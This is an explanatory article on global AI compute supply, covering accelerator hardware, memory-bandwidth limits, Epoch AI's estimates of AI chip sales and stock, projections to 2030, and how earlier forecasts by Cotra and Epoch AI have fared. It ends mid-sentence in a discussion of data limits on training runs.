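# Future global AI compute supply and the kinds of chips that may provide it

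## What AI compute is and how its supply is measured

AI compute is the computing power that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Data centres hold thousands of these chips.

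AI chips do two kinds of work. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The amount of training and inference the world can do in five or ten years depends on how many chips the industry can make, pay for and power, and on how much work each chip does. Those chips may no longer be GPUs, and a better kind of chip would do more work with the same factories and power stations.

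### One multiplication, and the chip that does it

A neural network consists mostly of tables of numbers called weights. To process text, the model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. If the list has 10,000 numbers and the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the chip multiplies each weight in the first row by the matching number in the list and adds up the products to get one number of the result. It then does the same for every other row. The table holds 100 million weights, and each requires one multiplication and one addition, so multiplying the list by the table takes 200 million operations.

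Because no row depends on any other, a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on thousands of rows at once. An accelerator uses most of its silicon to make this possible.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 essay series, divides any computer into logic, which does the operations, memory, which holds the numbers, and interconnect, which moves them between the two. In a finished accelerator, the logic sits on one or more dies, pieces cut from a silicon wafer. Each die also has a little SRAM, a fast memory that takes up a lot of chip area for the amount of data it holds. The logic sits beside several stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, has five stacks, and its Blackwell successor has eight (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). A common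 base connects the logic and memory in one package, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its method for this CoWoS.

Large models do not fit in one package, so the links between packages matter too. NVIDIA gives their bandwidth on Blackwell as 1,800 gigabytes per second, less than a quarter of the rate at which the chip reads its own memory. The most common arrangement connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack.

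Chip counts depend on whether they count dies or packages. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025. Epoch AI points out that this equals 3 million packages, since each Blackwell package contains two logic dies.

### Units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number performed per second, measures speed. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the amount of work to a distance, since the length of a road is not enough to determine how long the drive will take.

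Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, shows the difference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per weight per token, to estimate that the whole training run took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At its top 8-bit speed, one H100 would need about a century to do that much computation, while 10,000 would need under four days. Developers can therefore carry out a larger training run by using more chips, better chips or more time. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from larger numbers of chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer runs.

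Generating a token with Llama 3 70B takes far less compute than training the model, about 2 FLOP per weight, or 140 billion FLOP. But inference continues as long as the model has users, and once the model has processed about 45 trillion tokens, inference will have used as much compute as training did.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second. Chip designers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Projections that extend past growth in chip speed into the 2030s should therefore exclude the gains that came from using fewer bits.

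Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides each chip's highest rated speed in formats of 8 bits or more by that of an H100. For example, the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, has a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and counts as 0.26 H100e, which implies about 1,970 trillion operations per second for an H100.

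A chip's H100e value depends on which number formats are compared. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. By the halving rule, that is about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, or 2.3 H100e. Comparing the B200's 4-bit figure with the H100's 8-bit figure would instead give 4.6 H100e, and marketing comparisons often mix formats in a similar way.

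All of these speeds are peaks from a datasheet. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the ten thousand H100s in the example would take nine days instead of four.

The installed stock is all the AI computing capacity in existence at a given date, while new capacity is what the chips sold in a given quarter or year add to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is set to 100 units, then 200 units were added in 2025 and about 74 in 2024, so two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which hardly matters for now because the stock is so young, but would matter if sales stopped growing. Its count also includes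 some chips that have been sold but are not yet in a data centre.

### Why memory often sets the speed

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it reads them from memory, in bytes per second, and with it comes the rule on which most of the hardware debate turns. Engineers call it the roofline model:

speed = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

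A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity below which its arithmetic units are idle part of the time. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates a threshold of 20 operations per byte for an ordinary processor with 1 trillion FLOP/s and 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. For an H100, with 1,970 trillion FLOP/s and 3.35 terabytes per second, the threshold is about 590.

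A model the size of Llama 3 70B, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To generate one token, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3,350 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the time, and the chip generates at most 48 tokens per second while using about a third of one percent of its peak speed.

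The remedy is to process many tokens each time the chip reads the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. The table uses the same chip and model with increasing numbers of tokens, and accounts only for the weights.

| Tokens processed together | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second |
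|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.3% | 48 |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 2.3 ms | 11% | 1,500 |
| 294 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 100% | 14,000 |
| 4,096 | 20.9 ms | 291 ms | 100% | 14,000 |

Training belongs in the bottom row of the table. The whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once, and arithmetic limits the speed. The same is true of prefill, the phase in which the model processes a user's prompt. In decode, the phase in which it generates the answer, each new token depends on the one before, so a single conversation stays in the top row. Decode moves down the table only if the operator serves many users in one batch.

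The key-value cache limits batching. It is a record of a conversation's preceding tokens, which the model rereads at every step. Conversations can't share a cache, so memory bandwidth still limits this part of the work, however large the batch. The cache also takes up memory, which Patel and Singh put at 1.3 gigabytes per conversation for Llama 3 70B, with about 4,000 tokens of context in a 16-bit format. The H100 in the example has 10 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for seven such conversations, far fewer than 294. Operators spread models over many chips partly for this reason.

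The computing speed of GPUs has long been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

H100-equivalents therefore measure training capacity reasonably well but inference capacity poorly. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, which holds 141 gigabytes and delivers 4.8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's count puts the two chips in one category, although in the top row of the table an H200 would write 43% more tokens per second than an H100. Epoch AI has since added a tally of the memory bandwidth of the chips that designers ship. In November 2026 it also added an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through a long task. World capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by that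 index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The index is a calculation, though, and does not account for software quality. A Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times an H200. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. An error of that size on one model does not invalidate the index, but its exact ratios are less reliable than its general finding that supply for inference has grown faster than a count of FLOP/s implies.

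### From wafers to useful computation

Every projection of AI compute uses the same chain, whether or not its author writes it out. It has four links.

1. Wafers. TSMC prints the logic dies of nearly all leading AI chips on discs of silicon, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.
2. Packaged chips. TSMC joins the dies to HBM, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
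3. Powered servers. Manufacturers build the packages into racks with ordinary processors and network equipment, and someone provides a building, cooling and electricity.
4. Useful computation. The developers' software turns peak FLOP/s into finished work, at some utilisation.

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can run. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one year the industry could make logic dies for 10 million chips, package 8 million, get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 7 million, and power 6 million. Only 6 million chips could run, and doubling wafer production would not increase that number. If the power supply grew by half, to enough for 9 million chips, only 7 million could run because there would not be enough HBM for more. Epoch AI's view was that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, but the tightest constraint can change from year to year.

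Useful supply is the installed chips' peak performance multiplied by utilisation, the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, so better software can increase supply without more chips. Electricity supply provides a quick check on any forecast. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, a gigawatt can run at most a million chips, and fewer once cooling and the rest of the server are included.

Forecasts of AI compute supply can start from any link in the supply chain. Some extrapolate chip sales, some count TSMC's manufacturing capacity, and some add up planned power stations. Each method rests on the unstated assumption that the other links will grow fast enough to support the forecast. Disagreements between forecasts often come from that assumption.

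### What "different hardware" can mean

People who say that something other than GPUs will take over may mean one of several things, and the speed rule helps to distinguish these meanings.

An alternative to the GPU may be another digital architecture, meaning a different arrangement of arithmetic units, memory and connections on a chip that still computes with ordinary transistors. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are examples. Such a design can raise utilisation or lower the cost of a FLOP. Like GPUs, these chips are made by TSMC and need HBM, so switching to them changes who designs the world's compute but increases the total only to the extent that they get more compute from each wafer or watt.

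They may also mean chips that put the memory in a different place. Cerebras and Groq built chips that hold the model's weights in SRAM, next to the arithmetic units. Other designers put small processors into the memory dies themselves, or stack logic and memory on top of each other. All of these designs aim to increase memory bandwidth and reduce the energy used to move data. Patel and Singh note that, on an older manufacturing process, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation took only a few. The large gains for decode should come from these designs. Training is limited by arithmetic, so moving the memory speeds it up much less.

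The most radical proposals replace transistors that switch between 0 and 1 with light, analog memory cells or quantum states. *Transformative AI and Compute* judged in 2021 that paradigms other than digital computing were unlikely to matter to AI progress within ten years because they were so immature. Halfway through that period, Patel and Singh still find that photonic chips and neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, are not ready for production at the scale of the largest models. Under the speed rule, memory could limit even a mature device. An optical device that multiplied instantly but read its weights from the same HBM would cut the 0.07 milliseconds of multiplication in the example to zero, but the token would still take 20.9 milliseconds. Analog memory cells are more promising in this respect because they multiply where the weights are stored.

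## Counting the AI chips sold since 2022

No chip company publishes a full record of the AI chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates sales from what companies publish, mainly revenue, and made its database of these estimates public in January 2026. The database provides estimates of the starting amount and growth rate needed to project compute to 2030.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the computing capacity in the database, so the Nvidia estimate matters most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation that comes down to one line:

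chips sold = compute revenue × the chip model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports its data-centre compute revenue every quarter, separately from its sales of network equipment. This revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. The split between chip models is less certain. Nvidia's executives give partial figures on earnings calls, for example that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in early 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the rest. Epoch AI takes chip prices from press reports and analysts, and uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 sold in 2024.

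The B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, shows the arithmetic. In the third quarter of 2025 it brought in about $23 billion at roughly $43,000 per chip, which makes 541,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Each counts as 2.5 H100e, so that one product added about 1.4 million H100e in three months. (The B200 came out at 2.3 H100e in the previous section. Epoch AI uses the rating of Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack systems, which is 10% higher.)

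Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwell packages, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because the two errors partly cancel, the model's total in H100e is only about 7% below Huang's. However, Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would imply 5 million chips at Huang's average price of $25,000. The average price would have to be about $30,000 to bring the count close to 4 million. Sales of complete servers may explain some of the difference, or some of the revenue may belong to Blackwell.

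Counting Google's chips takes more steps, because Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres and publishes no sales figures. The chip company Broadcom arranges their production and sells them to Google. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, about 65% from custom accelerators and the rest from network chips. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this revenue to Google. To estimate the price of a TPU, it adds up the costs of the logic dies, HBM, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit. A margin of 60% means that a part costing $1,000 sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm estimates $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue.

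AMD, which competes with Nvidia in selling GPUs, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure, so Epoch AI has to separate the two. It relies mainly on AMD's statement that AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

### Where the count could be wrong

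Indirect estimates can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium2. In January 2026 the database listed 2.5 million of these chips, which Epoch AI had estimated from satellite images of data centres, company statements and analysts' reports. Epoch AI noted beside the entries that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million, but in February Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the 1.1 million excess chips amounted to 0.7 million H100e, only 5% of the world total at the time.

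In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom, though the intervals for Nvidia are narrower. Independent errors in the estimates for single products tend to cancel when Epoch AI adds the products together, but an error shared by all the estimates does not. For example, if chips sell for 10% less than analysts believe, every revenue-based count is too low.

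A count of chips sold should exclude unsold inventory. A count based on revenue does this, leaving out the perhaps 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia held at the start of 2026, but the TPU figures are based on Broadcom's production. Chips also take time to enter use after they are sold. Nvidia may record revenue when a server manufacturer takes the chip, before it reaches a data centre. The industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. This delay adds more uncertainty to estimates of how much AI the world could run on a given day than the price of an H100 does.

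Retired chips affect the total much less. The quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped every chip from those years, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower. Omitted chips have about as small an effect. Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and thinks that together they make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

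### How many, and how fast the number grows

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first public total, over 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City, not counting the rest of the data centre. The estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025 followed in May 2026. Much of the difference arises because the January data included Nvidia's sales only to late October.

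Based on the company figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, new capacity in the last quarter of 2025 was 4.5 million H100e. If quarterly sales have kept growing at a rate of 2.5 times per year, the industry sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September. This is a rough extrapolation that Epoch AI has not published, but one independent figure is consistent with it. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about double Google's figure three quarters earlier.

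The growth rate has fallen. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 3.3 times per year since 2022, and in October at about 2.5 times per year since 2024. The fourth-quarter figures in the table show why. The first three are sums of Epoch AI's product estimates, and the last is from Voronoi.

| Fourth quarter of | All makers covered (million H100e) | Nvidia and Google only (million H100e) | Nvidia and Google, multiple of a year earlier |
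|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.09 | 0.09 | |
| 2023 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| 2024 | 1.90 | 1.52 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The figures for Nvidia and Google are the better guide to growth because the data on other makers begin only in 2024. Epoch AI argues that this gap hardly affects its growth rate, since the other makers had less than 10% of production at the start of 2024. In its own data, however, their share for that quarter is about 25%. The effect is still modest, and growth since 2022 exceeds threefold per year for Nvidia and Google alone.

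Epoch AI got the growth factor of 3.3 by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, which assumes that sales grow by a constant factor. The fit had a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, which raised the estimate for the whole period. When the fit starts in 2024, Epoch AI gets 2.5. The fall from 3.3 to 2.5 therefore mostly reflects leaving out the growth in 2023, and doesn't mean that sales growth dropped by that much during 2026.

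The growth factor g per year converts to a doubling time by

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

For g = 2.5 this gives 9 months, for 3.3 it gives 7, and the sixfold pace of 2023 corresponds to under 5.

Most of the 2023 surge came from higher spending. An H100 had about three times the performance of its predecessor, the A100, at about two and a half times the price, so performance per dollar rose only modestly. Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled in one fiscal year, after ChatGPT set off a race to build data centres. Such a jump is hard to repeat now that spending is much larger. The largest cloud companies now increase their capital spending by about 70% per year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.2 times per year (1.7 × 1.3), close to the rate since 2024.

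Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Steady growth of 2.5 times per year could easily produce similar quarterly figures. The data cover only about ten quarters, and sales cluster around new chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so the weaker recent quarters may be a lull before Rubin sales begin. Sales figures from Rubin's first full year should show whether growth has slowed or the lull was temporary.

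### From new capacity to the stock in 2030

The stock tripled in 2025, which is faster than new capacity is growing. That can't last, and the reason is simple bookkeeping. With no retirements, the stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start plus the year's new capacity, so

growth factor of the stock = 1 + new capacity in the year ÷ stock at the start of the year

During 2025 the industry added about 13.3 million H100e to an initial 6.7 million, so the total stock tripled to 20 million. If new capacity grows 2.5 times per year, the industry adds 33 million in 2026, and the stock grows by a factor of 2.67. That factor falls to 2.56 the next year and 2.52 the year after. It approaches 2.5 because the initial chips become a tiny part of the total, and the rest is a sum of yearly additions, each 2.5 times the last. If new capacity instead stayed at 13.3 million every year, the stock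 would keep growing, but by factors of 1.67, 1.40 and 1.29 over the same three years.

For any forecast beyond two or three years, the growth rate that matters is therefore that of new capacity. The next table assumes that new capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2026, which brings the stock to 53 million H100e by the end of the year, and then applies three different rates from 2027. The figures are calculations from these assumptions, not forecasts. The last column also assumes that AI capital spending is about $1 trillion in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and that chips do 30% more work per dollar each year.

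| Yearly growth of new capacity from 2027 | Sold in 2030 (H100e) | Stock at end of 2030 (H100e) | Stock compared with end of 2025 | AI capital spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 95 million | 320 million | 16 times | $1 trillion |
| 2 times | 530 million | 1.1 billion | 53 times | $5.6 trillion |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion | 108 times | $14 trillion |

In the top row, spending stops growing after 2026 and all further growth comes from better chips. Even then, the stock in 2030 is 16 times that of 2025, because each year's purchases add to what companies already have. The bottom row continues the present trend, which requires spending more than a tenth of today's world output. If chips in 2030 used as much power per H100e as a B300, the chips alone would draw about 1,200 gigawatts, more than a hundred times what the whole stock needed in January 2026. Chips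 will become more efficient, but probably not by enough to make that row easy to believe. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of seven, far more than any plausible error in the count of chips already sold, so a more accurate count would barely narrow the range for 2030.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI traced chip purchases to their buyers and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, and Meta a tenth. The five companies' chips are mostly in American data centres, and the United States has received an estimated 72% of AI compute since 2022.

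The developers of the most advanced models mostly rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with cloud customers and with the systems that pick advertisements and videos. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% interval |
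|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI received the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. The resulting estimate grows 17-fold in two years. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because they depend on guesses about how the parent companies divide their machines.

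Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's running chips if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six. Much of the world's AI compute went to other work at the end of 2025, and this has allowed the leading developers to expand their compute faster than the industry as a whole. For example, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled.

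Epoch AI considers what happens if that continues. If two developers with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. But new capacity is growing 2.5-fold per year, and the world total will soon grow at that rate too. The same two developers would then reach 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow no faster than chip production. The largest training runs could therefore slow down sharply around the end of the decade even if chip sales stay on trend.

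### What a count of FLOP/s leaves out

There is a serious case against forecasting from these totals, partly because they all measure peak FLOP/s and leave out utilisation. Well-tuned workloads reach 35% to 50% of a chip's peak, while others reach only 10% to 20%. Operators can also get more answers per second from the same peak FLOP/s by splitting inference between two groups of GPUs, one for prefill and one for decode, so that each group does the work that suits it.

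The case grows stronger as chip designs diverge. Groq's chip has no HBM, so it adds nothing to a tally of HBM bandwidth, yet it reads its on-chip memory at 150 terabytes per second, more than fifteen times the rate of a B200. Each design also has its own bottleneck. Cerebras depends on a special TSMC process for making wafer-sized chips, Groq needs a very large number of chips to hold one big model, and GPUs are limited mainly by low utilisation. If engineers remove one of these bottlenecks, that design may improve suddenly, which a trend line fitted to GPUs would not predict.

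Design work may also speed up. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described an AI tool that adapts the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. Cheaper design work would especially help specialised chips, because their makers spread the cost over fewer sales. On this view, forecasters should replace the single trend line with a separate model for each architecture and track its bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and deployment. But GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028, and extrapolating from them may be fairly accurate until then.

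Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index provides a partial test of the critics' claim that a FLOP/s count can miss a large part of the growth in useful supply. The index rates chips on running AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps). It grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, which supports the claim. However, the critics expect unfamiliar architectures to cause the undercount, and this difference arose among ordinary GPUs and TPUs. The chip sales behind the index do not include Groq or Cerebras.

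The index rates the GB300, the rack version of the B300, at eight times an H200, although it has only 2.5 times the peak FLOP/s and about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The rest of the gap has to come from the amount of memory and the links between chips. According to SemiAnalysis, both matter for agents because their long conversations fill the HBM with key-value caches, which operators have to move quickly between machines to avoid processing the same text again. A count of memory bandwidth alone would therefore also be inadequate, although it comes closer than FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a combined HBM bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, and that this figure has grown 4.0 to 4.5 times per year.

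The GB300's shortfall in the Kimi K3 check makes it less clear how reliable the 4.6 figure is. The index's growth rate still holds if it overrates old and new systems equally, but much of the gap with FLOP/s could disappear if it mainly overrates the newest racks, which make up more of recent sales. Measurement would settle this better than a formula. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt. This kind of test accounts for utilisation and works for any architecture, but it can't supply a figure for 2030 because it only works on machines that already exist.

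The extrapolation runs to 2030, but the critics accept a GPU trend line only through 2028. The 2.2 billion H100e projected for 2030 could therefore represent quite different amounts of useful work, depending on which chips the industry has bought by then.

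## Three published projections and how they have fared

Earlier forecasters had no chip counts from which to extrapolate sales, so they used other methods. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute a very rich buyer could afford. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the available power, chips and data could support. In April 2025, Romeo Dean added up the chips that factories were likely to make. Enough time has passed to compare their assumptions with what happened.

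### Cotra: spending divided by price

Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Lennart Heim took her model apart a year later in *Transformative AI and Compute*. It multiplies three numbers:

affordable compute = money for one training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

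FLOP per dollar is the inverse of price, so the first two numbers amount to spending divided by price. Algorithmic progress is how much less compute developers need than in 2020 to get the same result, and it does not affect how many chips exist.

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 32% per year, and levels off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. She considered this probably the least informed part of her model. To check that such growth was plausible, she listed possible sources of a large gain over about 20 years.

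| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with low-precision arithmetic and faster connections | 6 |
| Chip makers spread their research costs over more years, because designs change more slowly | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years, for the same reason | 2 |
| Larger production runs, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

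The factors multiply to 144, somewhat less than the 256 that a doubling every 2.5 years gives over 20 years. The table also includes a gain for buyers either way, with better chips if chip design keeps improving and cheaper ones if it stalls. Nvidia has gone from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin since 2022, so the gains that depend on slower change are still untested.

Heim sorts hardware progress into Moore's law, chip architecture and hardware paradigm, because no single trend explains past progress. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The speed of ordinary processors kept pace with it until about 2005. AI then got a large gain from a change of architecture, when researchers moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. Changes of hardware paradigm, such as the moves from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, are rarer.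 Cotra's factor of 144 is the product of 3 from Moore's law, 6 from architecture and 8 from economics, with nothing from a new paradigm.

The factor for architecture could be much too low. Bitcoin miners use chips that compute one fixed function and are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. Heim found no equivalent for AI in 2021, because neural networks have no single function to build into a chip. He thought specialised chips could bring gains of that size if developers settled on one kind of model.

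Cotra's price forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's database lists an A100 sold in 2022 at $12,000 and 0.32 H100e, or $38,000 per H100e. The B300 of late 2025 cost about $17,200 per H100e. FLOP per dollar rose 2.2-fold in about three years, close to the 2.3-fold rise that Cotra's rate implies. If the A100 cost $15,000, a figure Epoch AI has also used, the gain would be 2.8-fold. Both estimates compare 8-bit speeds, whereas Cotra counted lower precision as part of the gain. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over the same period got a further twofold gain.

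Cotra's spending limit is harder to judge. She thought one actor might spend up to 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run, and compared this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which took around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. At the time, the most expensive run in a published paper had cost roughly $1 million. One percent of US GDP is now about $330 billion, and no run has come near that. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, but this covers inference and experiments as well as training. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

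If OpenAI's budget kept tripling and one run took a third of it, that run would pass Cotra's limit in 2029. The budget probably can't grow that fast for so long, since the whole industry's capital spending on AI already equals about 3% of US GDP.

Dividing spending by price assumes that a buyer can get any quantity at that price, a weakness that matters more now than it did in 2020. If an H100e costs $17,200, lasts four years and runs at Cotra's assumed utilisation of one third, each dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and $330 billion buys 1.6 × 10³⁰. To finish that much computation in four months, a developer would need about 230 million H100e, more than ten times the world's stock at the end of 2025. A forecast for the next few years therefore has to account for where the chips would come from.

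### Epoch AI: the lowest of four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a training run each of four physical inputs would allow by 2030. The compute of the largest runs had been growing about fourfold per year and had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,100 (4⁶), to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Limit | Available for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
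|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer of the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The power estimate compares the power a training run would need with the power available. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, each of which needed 1,700 watts including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would then grow by a factor of 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

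Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. Epoch AI expected a single campus to get only 1 to 5 gigawatts, so the company would have to spread the run over several sites. The delay between sites would be tolerable, because even data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre could synchronise in about a tenth of a second.

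For chips, Epoch AI projected that the number of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% per year, in line with packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. It assumed that the leading developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's stock and use most of it for training. In the median projection, a single training run could use 100 million H100 equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

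The data limit follows from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, by which a developer gets the most from a compute budget by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so

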